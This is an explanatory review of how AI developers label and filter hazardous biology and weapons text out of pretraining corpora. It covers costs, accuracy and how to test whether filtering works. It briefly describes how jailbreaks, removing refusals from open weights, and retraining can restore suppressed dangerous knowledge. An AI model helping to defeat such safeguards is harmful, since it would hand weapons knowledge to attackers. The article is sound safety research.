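# How much labeling of hazardous data is enough to shape what large models learn

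## What does it mean to label hazardous training data, and what would count as enough?

Labeling hazardous training data means marking the text in a language model's training material that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so that the developer can stop the model from learning it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a corpus, a collection of documents that come mostly from the web. Modern corpora contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so there is a great deal of text to label.

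At every position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it, also called weights) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's average error, called its loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Researchers can measure loss separately on any kind of text. A model that predicts philosophy papers well but medical papers badly probably knows little medicine.

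### Why developers act on the data

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Developers apply the usual safeguards only after pretraining. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and unlearning methods alter the model to suppress its knowledge of a particular subject. But users keep finding prompts that get past refusals (jailbreaks), and a little further training can restore suppressed knowledge.

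The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever holds a copy can disable outside filters and train the refusals away. The developer cannot recall the copies, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. A model's ignorance would be a different kind of safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, a research summary for general readers, EleutherAI gives the example of bomb-making: a model with no knowledge of the subject would probably be of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it answered every question.

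Researchers first filtered training data for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, and only later for dangerous knowledge. In 2021, Helen Ngo and colleagues used a language model to score web documents by how likely certain harmful phrases were to follow them, and removed those that scored highest. The same year, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, reported that reducing toxicity, as measured automatically, also made models worse at modeling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. It is uncertain how far these lessons apply to dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's summary, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that filtering toxic text from training data has sometimes made models easier to attack. They suspect that toxicity is a general tendency that a model may need to recognize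 in order to avoid, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents, and a model won't learn them if those documents are missing. This is a hypothesis, though it fits their results in biology.

### From document to decision

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to find biology with some bearing on weapons in a corpus of about 410 million documents. The filter first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from papers chosen by experts. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the corpus, go straight into training. Suppose a web page about how manufacturers produce flu vaccines uses "inactivated vaccine" and "viral evolution", which are both on the list. That page goes on to a classifier, a much smaller model that sorts text into categories.

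The classifier scores each chunk of a page from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the filter discards the whole page. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 because they preferred to lose some good pages rather than keep bad ones. Taking the scores at face value, a single chunk with about a 1% chance of being hazardous was enough to remove a page. In the last phase of training, which used a richer mix of scientific text, this threshold removed about 5% of documents, while a variant with a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

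Any such decision has four possible outcomes. The counts below are approximate. They come from applying the error rates that O'Brien and colleagues report for the blocklist alone to a test set the size of theirs, about 30,300 documents.

| | Filter flags the document | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Caught: 10,600 | Missed (false negative): 200 |
| **Harmless** | False alarm: 13,500 | Correctly passed: 6,000 |

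Recall is the share of hazardous text that the filter flags, here 10,600 out of 10,800, or 98%. Precision is the share of flagged text that is hazardous, here 10,600 out of 24,100, or 44%. The false alarms look worse than they would on ordinary web text, because the researchers stocked the test set with biology papers and with pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

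The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for the blocklist comes to 0.61 out of 1. F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which is questionable for hazardous data because a false alarm removes one useful page, while a miss may let the model learn something dangerous. A filter with a mediocre F1 can therefore still be adequate.

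A classifier can also score well on test documents and still fail to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The one with the highest F1, 0.96, needed too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they added it as a second step after a lighter classifier that scored 0.94. The two-step filter did worse than the lighter classifier alone, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. Checking whether a filter works therefore requires training a model on the filtered data.

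### What a label sets in motion

The simplest response is to remove flagged documents, as O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. did, but this also discards any harmless sentences in them.

A finer method is to label individual tokens and mask them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two versions. In the first, the model still processes the flagged tokens as context for what follows but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the flagged tokens, so the model never processes them, and the surrounding sentence loses some of its meaning.

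Developers can also use labels to control where in the model learning happens. In gradient routing, flagged text updates only a reserved group of parameters, which the developer can later switch off. Developers can also keep hazardous text in the training data but mark it with a special token, which they can later use to steer the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained with such tokens still acquires the hazardous knowledge, and that a jailbreak may bring it out.

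### Two meanings of "few labels"

A claim that a method needs few labels can refer to the examples used to train a classifier or to the documents that the classifier then labels. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 labeled examples, about a third of them machine-written variations on real papers. This hand-picked sample was small, roughly one example for every two thousand documents in the corpus, but the trained classifier labeled all 410 million documents. Full filtering means removing everything that such a classifier flags.

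Labeling is sparse when much of the training data has no reliable label. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) divides training data into text the model should not learn from (the forget domain), text it should learn from (the retain domain) and an unlabeled remainder. The remainder is intended for text the classifier is unsure about. In the main experiment, on English Wikipedia, the researchers labeled the biology articles as forget data and a random tenth of everything else as retain data, and left the other nine tenths unlabeled. A topic classifier had already sorted every article, so the experiment simulated a shortage of labels.

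A full filter treats any text it does not flag as safe, so a hazardous page it misses becomes ordinary training text. A method built for sparse labeling has to assume that some of the unlabeled text is hazardous.

### Harmless stand-ins

Few of these experiments involve dangerous material. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers mostly train small ones, which are too weak to show dangerous abilities whether or not their data is filtered. Publishing the hazardous text would also be unwise. Researchers therefore use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the dangerous one. Rathi and Radford tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. These results carry over only if dangerous knowledge behaves like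 the proxy. One reason to doubt that it does is that biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, which Shilov and colleagues acknowledge is probably a much larger share than hazardous text has in a web corpus.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, comes closer to the real concern. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge that borders on weapons work, and directly dangerous instructions. The questions come from the middle level. One is about which viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes into cells, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know. They reasoned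 that a model without the middle level would lack the most dangerous level too. To check this, they held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and found that two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker if it fails the questions, but a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

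### Four tests of "enough"

The most direct test is a benchmark score in the forget domain. Guessing gives 25% on four-choice questions, so the relevant measure is the margin above 25%. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. That 2.9-point drop is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over chance.

Compute slowdown measures the effect of filtering in terms of compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on the forget domain against their training compute. They use the plot to find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss as the filtered one. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that amount. For the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing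 medical tokens with placeholders gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, and removing medical documents gave one of about 30. The model trained with placeholders therefore had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Someone with a copy of the model can try to restore the removed knowledge, so another test is how much retraining that takes. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology and counted the tokens needed to match a model whose biology knowledge had never been removed. This took 13 million tokens after a standard unlearning method and 92 million after strict filtering.

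The remaining test measures damage to the retain domain, which tends to appear first in neighboring subjects, such as biology when the target is medicine. O'Brien and colleagues found that their strictest filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 44.9% to 43.2%.

These tests can rank the same methods differently. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had gone through unlearning. Before retraining, the unlearned model had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so unlearning ranked best by that measure. But the unlearned model recovered with about a thirteenth of the retraining that the placeholder model needed, because unlearning had suppressed knowledge that the placeholder model had never acquired.

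Benchmarks also can't distinguish well between models that score near chance. Models from both of Rathi and Radford's filtering methods scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, so that test could barely separate the methods, even though their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. Loss, which masking acts on directly, may instead exaggerate how much ability was removed, so the two researchers also gave their largest models exam questions.

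How much a model seems to know also depends on the form of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Three language models that saw only the answer options all got the same 32% of the items right. The strictly filtered model scored about 40% on the full set and about 35% with those items removed. When it had to rate each answer without seeing the others, it scored 24%, which is no better than guessing.

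The retain test usually conflicts with the other three, because a lower threshold removes more of both hazardous and harmless text. How to weigh the tests depends on how people will access the model. If the weights are public, how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge matters most, since anyone with the data and hardware can retrain the model. If users can reach the model only through the developer's service, what it can answer without retraining matters more, and a company may reasonably accept a weaker filter to keep the model useful to biologists.

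## What does it cost to label a whole training corpus?

The most visible requirement for labeling is computation, because a model has to process text before it can label it. O'Brien and colleagues published detailed figures for the computation their biology filter used.

### A two-stage pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from 15,231 of the 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had collected as bearing on biological weapons. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, picked out scientific terms in these papers that rarely appear in general text, then judged each term again on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. Checking documents for the remaining terms takes little computation and needs no GPUs, the chips that train and run language models. This stage sent the classifier 8.4% of documents in the main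 phase of pretraining and 9.4% in the last phase.

The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, which has about 395 million parameters. About 74,000 of its 198,184 training examples were papers from the WMDP collections. For the rest, Llama models rewrote papers as lecture transcripts, exams or articles (about 64,000 examples) and labeled web pages that the blocklist had flagged (about 60,000). The researchers added these because a classifier trained only on scientific papers might fail on other kinds of text in a web corpus.

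Building this filter and running it over both phases took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, 0.83% as many as training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. But the filtering run used 18% as much GPU time as one training run. It occupied 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. Each GPU did only about one seventy-fifth as much arithmetic per hour during filtering as during training, and may have spent much of that time waiting for the keyword matching, which runs on ordinary processors. Developers pay for GPUs by the hour, so even a filter that needs little arithmetic can be a noticeable expense for a small project.

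### A rule of thumb for compute

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a model with N parameters does about 2N operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about 4N more operations, twice as many, because it has to do calculations for both the parameters and the inputs of each layer (*CWM*, a 2025 report on a code-writing model). Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

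A classifier with n parameters only has to process the text, at 2n operations per token. If the corpus has D tokens and the classifier reads a share f of them, then

labeling compute ÷ training compute = (f × 2nD) ÷ (6ND) = f × n ÷ 3N

Labeling adds the same percentage to training compute whatever the size of the corpus, because a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as much computation both to label and to train on. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active ones. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes such a model, with 11 billion active parameters. Labeling that model's whole corpus with ModernBERT-Large would add 1.2% to the training compute. The model's developers ran six small classifiers over every web document to judge its quality. Each classifier adds to the total computation, as it would for a developer with separate ones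 for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

For O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 1.9% of training compute if the classifier reads every document. The blocklist escalated only 8.4% of documents, which lowers the estimate to 0.16%, about a fifth of the 0.83% they report. Most of the difference comes from preparation. Llama's labeling and writing account for about two thirds of the reported total, and training the classifier accounts for another 2% of that total. The rest, 0.25% of training compute, went to scoring the corpus.

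Their 0.25% is still more than the rule's 0.16%, even though their accounting makes labeling look like a smaller share of training compute. They measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token in training, where the rule assumes 6, mainly because their GPUs repeated some calculations to save memory. (Their appendix also gives the backward pass as 2 operations per parameter per token, which seems to be a slip, since the formula's total of 6 requires 4.) At 8.3, reading the whole corpus would take 1.4% of training compute. To reach 0.25%, the classifier must have read about 18% of the tokens, twice the share of documents, probably because longer documents have more chances to contain two listed terms. The share f should therefore be counted in tokens.

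The table applies the rule to other sizes of labeler and model.

| Labeler | Model being trained | Labeler reads everything | Labeler reads 18% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395 million parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| 395 million | 100 billion | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.3% | 0.24% |
| 70 billion | 100 billion | 23% | 4.2% |

A developer training a 100-billion-parameter model could therefore use 1% of its compute to run a 3-billion-parameter labeler on the whole corpus, or a labeler of about 17 billion parameters on only the escalated part.

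The rule assumes that the developer labels each token once and trains on it once. Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so their classifier also had to process text that they never used. But one set of labels can serve several models. The rule also leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

### Screening first

O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline is a cascade, in which a fast filter selects the text that a slower one checks. The more text the fast filter can safely pass on its own, the more computation is saved. In *Luxical* (2025), DatologyAI, a data-curation company, timed several classifiers on web pages. fastText, a simple classifier that counts short sequences of words, processed 19 megabytes of text per second, and DatologyAI's own word-based tool processed 23. A small neural classifier of the same general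 type as ModernBERT processed 1.6, even with a GPU.

A fast first filter is of little use if it has to send half the corpus to the second stage to avoid missing hazardous documents. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI tested a basic fastText classifier on finding mathematics. At one threshold, the classifier kept 4% of the corpus and found 75% of the pages on websites that people had vetted as mathematical. At a lower threshold, it found 98.5% of those pages but kept 48% of the corpus. Essential AI did little to tune this classifier, so a better one might do well. But filtering hazardous data requires high recall, and a second stage cannot recover anything that the first has passed as safe. For example, the 2% of hazardous test documents that O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist missed would never have reached ModernBERT.

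### Distilling an expensive labeler

The most capable models usually make the best labelers, but they are too expensive to run over a whole corpus. Labeling all 550 billion tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' data with Llama 3.3 70B would have taken about two and a half times as much compute as training their model. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also too expensive. Their lighter classifier was a fine-tuned model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model in the same family as Sonnet.

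Developers usually get around this by distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) labels a sample and a small one (the student) learns to reproduce its labels. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter built this way to select educational web pages. Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages, and a small classifier trained on most of those scores then rated all 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. Llama would have needed about a million GPU-hours just to read the corpus at the speed that O'Brien and colleagues' GPUs reached in training. Rathi and Radford similarly distilled classifiers that label individual tokens with little compute.

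Essential AI distilled a labeler for a corpus of 24 trillion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter teacher labeled about 105 million documents by subject, type and quality, and a student with 0.5 billion parameters then labeled all 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours. The student was 50 times as fast as the teacher. Shrinking the model alone made labeling only 3.6 times as fast, because the student still wrote long answers, one token at a time. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 gave another factor of ten, and dropping the instructions from the prompt gave the rest. The n ÷ 3N rule counts only reading, so it can badly underestimate the compute needed by a labeler that writes out its reasoning.

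The student's labels agreed with those of two stronger models almost as well as the teacher's did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, average agreement fell from 0.74 for the teacher to about 0.72 for the student. Some categories changed much more. For errors left over from extracting text from web pages, agreement on a random sample fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A developer distilling a hazard classifier would therefore have to check agreement on the hazard category separately.

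Labelers of intermediate size are also becoming practical. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that rates documents on 18 properties, including how harmful their content is. It uses 10.3 H100 GPU-hours per million documents. At that rate, labeling all of the roughly 500 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' two phases, without screening them first, would take about 5,100 GPU-hours, a third of one of their training runs. The commercial models that Idahl and colleagues used as teachers sometimes refused to label problematic documents, so the researchers had to label a small number by hand. Such refusals are a bigger obstacle for hazardous text than for other kinds. A company with its own models can avoid them by using a version without the usual refusals, as Chen and colleagues did when they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their harmful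 test documents.

Labeling at this scale is already routine. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team labeled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data for safety, among other categories.

### What expert labels cost

Someone still has to decide what the teacher should count as hazardous and check that it does. Little public information exists on what experts charge for this. The closest figure is the cost of WMDP, which was $200,000 or more, or about $48 for each of its 4,157 questions. Li and colleagues had at least two experts from different organizations check every question, so the $48 covers much more than a quick yes-or-no judgment. At that price, labeling a training set as large as O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $9.5 million, and labeling all 410 million documents in their main corpus about $20 billion.

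Another comparison comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that its tasks cost at least $500,000 to write and validate, against less than $1,000 for a larger set of machine-written ones. The estimate multiplies 30 tasks per occupation by five reviews each, 109 minutes per review and the average wage. This rough estimate implies pay of about $47 an hour. If an expert on that wage could judge a document in five minutes, each label would cost about $4. Labeling O'Brien and colleagues' training set would then cost about $800,000, and labeling their whole corpus about $1.6 billion. Specialists in weapons-related biology probably earn more.

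By either estimate, experts can't label a whole corpus, but they can label a sample large enough to train or test a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues avoided even that expense by reusing WMDP's existing collection of scientific papers. WMDP's experts had chosen the hazardous papers while writing its questions, and had assembled the general biology papers partly by excluding keywords. Reusing these papers tied the filter to that collection, so a developer worried about a different hazard would need to pay for a new collection.

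Writing the definition takes time too. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on the instructions for their 18 properties. The instructions run to about 8,000 words, include borderline examples, and deal mostly with ordinary questions such as writing quality. A definition of dangerous biology would need specialists, and their disagreements could take longer to settle.

### Discarded text, changed definitions and late discoveries

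A filter also discards harmless text. The amount lost is rarely a problem in itself, since web data is plentiful and developers already reject most of it. The educational filter in *The FineWeb Datasets* kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the text they removed by training on some of the remaining text twice.

But good scientific text is harder to replace, and a biology filter's false alarms fall mainly on scientific writing. Idahl and colleagues cite a finding that standard rules for cleaning web text discard 18% of high-quality tokens. Those rules don't target hazards, but they show how much good text a crude filter can discard. A more precise second stage can recover some of it. In the last phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.4% of documents. The classifier reduced this to 5.0%, saving about 3.9 million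 documents. It used roughly 0.025% of the training compute, which seems very little for the amount of text saved. O'Brien and colleagues saw so little harm from removing about a tenth of the data that they now consider too little filtering a more common problem than too much.

If the definition of hazard changes, the amount of extra work depends on what the developer has stored. With the classifier's scores, the developer can move the threshold with almost no extra computation. With topic labels, Essential AI reports that a researcher can write a query for a new chemistry dataset in under 15 minutes, without training a classifier. But stored labels help only if they record the distinction the new definition relies on. Essential AI added categories after its teacher model had labeled the sample of 105 million documents, so it had to run the model over the sample again. At the speed the company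 reports, one pass takes at least 20,000 GPU-hours.

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes a way to relabel a corpus with less compute when the labeling definition changes. A fixed model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. The developer stores the embeddings and trains only a small scorer on them, with about a million parameters. For a new definition, the developer replaces the scorer and doesn't have to process the documents again. This might work less well for hazards than for writing quality, because an embedding that separates biology from cooking may not preserve the difference between a vaccine protocol and a dangerous modification of the same virus.

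Labeling mistakes found after training take the most compute to fix, because correcting the labels doesn't change what the model has learned. The developer has to retrain the model or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards, which is less reliable. For O'Brien and colleagues, another full training run would take more than five times as many GPU-hours as the filtering did. Fixing an error confined to the last phase of training would take less, since that phase covers only an eleventh of the tokens. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens would take about 7 million GPU-hours at the efficiency O'Brien and colleagues achieved. By the rule of thumb, that run would use about 760 times the compute ModernBERT-Large would need to process the whole corpus.

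Extra labeling can therefore be worthwhile even if it rarely prevents a full retraining. Spending another 1% of training compute on labels saves compute on average if it lowers the chance of a full retraining by more than one percentage point. Developers can also look for errors by training small models on the filtered data first, though comparing several filters this way requires training a model for each.

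GPU time can be a real constraint for a small project, as O'Brien and colleagues' 18% shows. For a large developer, Essential AI's 90,000 GPU-hours would be only about 1.3% of the time needed to train that 100-billion-parameter model on the same text. At that scale, the scarce resource is the expert judgment needed to define hazard clearly and provide enough reliable examples to train and test a classifier. A developer with a poor definition can use more compute to apply it to more text, but that won't correct the definition, and the developer will then lose scientific text or have to train the model again.

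## How accurate are the labels, and do they stay accurate?

Developers usually test a filter on a set of documents in which hazardous text is common, then run it on a corpus in which hazardous text is rare. If 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is hazardous, the corpus contains a billion hazardous tokens. A filter with the 98% recall and 44% precision that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist would catch 980 million of them and miss 20 million. Those 980 million would be 44% of everything it flagged, so it would flag about 2.23 billion tokens in total. About 1.25 billion of the discarded tokens would be harmless, or 0.125% of the corpus, a loss that few developers would mind.

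The 44% is far too optimistic for such a corpus, though, because precision depends on how common the hazardous text is. If π is the hazardous share of the text, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless text that the filter flags), then

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

On the test set, the blocklist flagged 69% of the harmless documents. Its precision was as high as 44% only because 36% of the test documents were hazardous. If 0.1% of documents were hazardous (π = 0.1%), a filter with 98% recall would have to flag no more than one in 800 harmless documents to reach the same precision.

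When harmful text is rare, even a filter that seldom raises false alarms can flag mostly harmless text. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, found 88.6% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.3% on English text. If one message in a thousand were harmful, only about 6% of the messages the service flagged would be harmful. For categories where the service raised no false alarms, *SITO* calculates precision from the highest false-positive rate that the data could plausibly allow. This is sensible because a filter that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless documents could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which would bring precision below 10% at 0.1% prevalence.

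### What the 98% and the 44% measure

Shilov and colleagues quote the two figures as the accuracy of a classifier, but those figures are for the keyword blocklist alone, without the ModernBERT classifier that reviews the pages the blocklist flags. The blocklist's precision varies widely depending on the documents. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on O'Brien and colleagues' counts.

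| Documents | Hazardous share | Precision of the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and machine-written variations on them | 43% | 58% |
| The same, plus web pages that the blocklist had flagged | 36% | 44% |
| Flagged web pages only, as judged by Llama | 11% | 11% |
| The whole web corpus, if 0.1% of it were hazardous | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The third row is probably the best guide to how the blocklist performed in practice. Llama classified about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and labeled about 8,500 hazardous. If those pages were typical, the blocklist removed about 34.5 million documents from the main corpus, about 30 million of them harmless.

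The same figures suggest that about 1% of the corpus met the researchers' definition of hazardous, ten times the share in the example above. ModernBERT flagged almost the same share, 0.94%, at a threshold of 0.5, but this is weak confirmation because it was trained partly on Llama's labels. The definition was broad, since the researchers told Llama to count borderline text as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. Under a narrower definition, less text would count as hazardous, and the blocklist's precision would be even lower.

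The 98% recall may overstate how much hazardous text the blocklist catches. Llama judged only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the test set included no hazardous web pages that the blocklist had missed. The other hazardous test documents were papers from the WMDP collection or variations on them, and the blocklist's terms came from other papers in that collection. The 98% therefore measures how well the blocklist recognizes papers like the ones its terms came from, and leaves out hazardous web pages that contain fewer than two of those terms, perhaps because their writers used plainer language.

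O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the training corpus, because labeling enough of it would have been too hard. They infer that recall was high because the filtered models' scores on WMDP fell close to chance. This is good evidence about the knowledge WMDP tests, but the questions and the papers have the same origin, so a topic missing from the papers could also be missing from the questions and go unnoticed.

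A classifier that grades harm can give its highest grade mostly to benign documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored a web corpus with a general harm classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, regrade a sample. Of 975 documents the classifier had graded 5, Opus confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code, spam and domain ownership records.

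Opus also regraded 1,000 documents with a grade of 3 or 4 and found three severe ones. If that rate holds across the corpus, grades 3 and 4 contain more than a quarter of the severe documents in grades 3 to 5, because they cover 3.7% of the corpus and grade 5 covers only 1.0%. This estimate is rough because it depends on three documents. A developer who removed only grade 5 would discard about 36 less serious documents for each severe one and could still leave a sizable share of the severe ones in place. Minder and colleagues set their threshold low, at grade 3, because they were adding short moral reflections to the flagged documents, and a false alarm only added a reflection to harmless text.

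### Six classifiers and a synthetic test set

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of recognizing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

- They fine-tuned a small language model on labeled harmful and harmless text.
- They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content, which they call a constitution, and asked it to flag violations. A second version of this prompt used a definition with a different emphasis.
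- They fine-tuned a model on harmful documents and compared its loss on each new document with that of the original model. A document that the specialized model predicts much better probably resembles the harmful ones.
- They made the same comparison without fine-tuning, by putting harmful documents in the model's prompt as examples.
- They trained a fastText classifier on words and pairs of words.
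- They matched documents against a list of names associated with weapons and measured how densely the names occurred.

The researchers had no labeled documents to test these on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For harmless documents, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For harmful ones, a version of it without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. The prompted Claude classifier scored the F1 of 0.96 mentioned earlier, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The researchers did not score the list of names this way because it covers only part of the hazard.

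These classifiers would be much less precise at realistic base rates. Suppose that half of the test documents were harmful and that each classifier made as many misses as false alarms. If only 0.1% of documents were harmful, a classifier that had scored an F1 of 0.96 on the test would have a precision of 2.3%, and one that had scored 0.94 would have a precision of 1.5%. A developer can raise the threshold to improve precision, but the classifier will then miss more harmful documents.

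Claude was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers scanned theirs with the small model and tried two additions. A parallel check against the list of names gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that used those names. The two-step filter, which combined the small model with the prompted Claude classifier, did worse than the small model alone.

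A second step that reviews flagged documents can only return some of them to the training data, which helps if they are harmless and hurts if they are hazardous. On the synthetic test, Claude made few mistakes of either kind. On real web pages, it seems to have returned enough hazardous documents to cancel the benefit of filtering. The slight rise in the WMDP score may be noise, or it may come from the replacement documents that the researchers drew from a larger pool to keep the datasets the same size. The score could rise if the filter removed unhelpful pages and some of the replacements contained useful science.

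Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be easier to learn from examples than to define in a prompt. There are more specific reasons to doubt the test because of its design. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents and also powered the best classifier, so they may have been unusually easy for it to classify. All of them were answers to questions, whereas a web corpus also contains forum threads, half-extracted tables and lab protocols. The harmful and harmless documents came from separate sets of questions, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the topic of the question and would seldom have to classify something like a vaccine paper that also describes a dangerous technique.

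A synthetic test can reveal that a classifier doesn't work at all, but a gap of 0.02 in F1 is a poor basis for choosing between two working classifiers. The filter that lowered WMDP accuracy by 2.9 points used only the small model. The scores with and without filtering are each uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Filtering caused no significant loss on any of the harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology.

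### Checking the text that passed

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that these contained the information they wanted to remove. This check estimates precision, but estimating recall requires reading text that the filter let through.

The simplest way to check for hazardous documents that the labels missed is to have experts read a random sample of the unflagged documents. If a share p of those documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. By this "rule of three", if experts find no hazardous documents in the sample, they can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 30,000, that limit is one in 10,000, which still allows up to 50,000 misses among 500 million unflagged documents.

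Whether 50,000 misses is a lot depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught. If it caught 450,000, recall could be as low as 90%, even though the audit found nothing. At the $4 per expert label estimated earlier, reading the 30,000 documents would cost about $120,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million, or 500 misses, would require reading three million documents without finding a hazardous one, which would cost about $12 million. The bound also rises quickly if reviewers find any hazardous documents. Finding three among 30,000 would suggest a rate of one in 10,000, but the true rate could be as high as about one in 3,900.

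All of this assumes that reviewers recognize every hazardous document they read. If they catch only a share d, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). This changes little for careful human experts. But suppose a developer saves money by having a language model read the sample. If the model has the same blind spots as the filter, d would be close to zero for the hazardous documents the filter missed, and the developer could be badly misled.

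Reviewers also disagree with each other. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for hateful or sexual text, using web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They agreed on whether to remove a sentence 85% of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because both usually wanted to keep the text. Their agreement score was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, but the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure would probably differ for a random sample.

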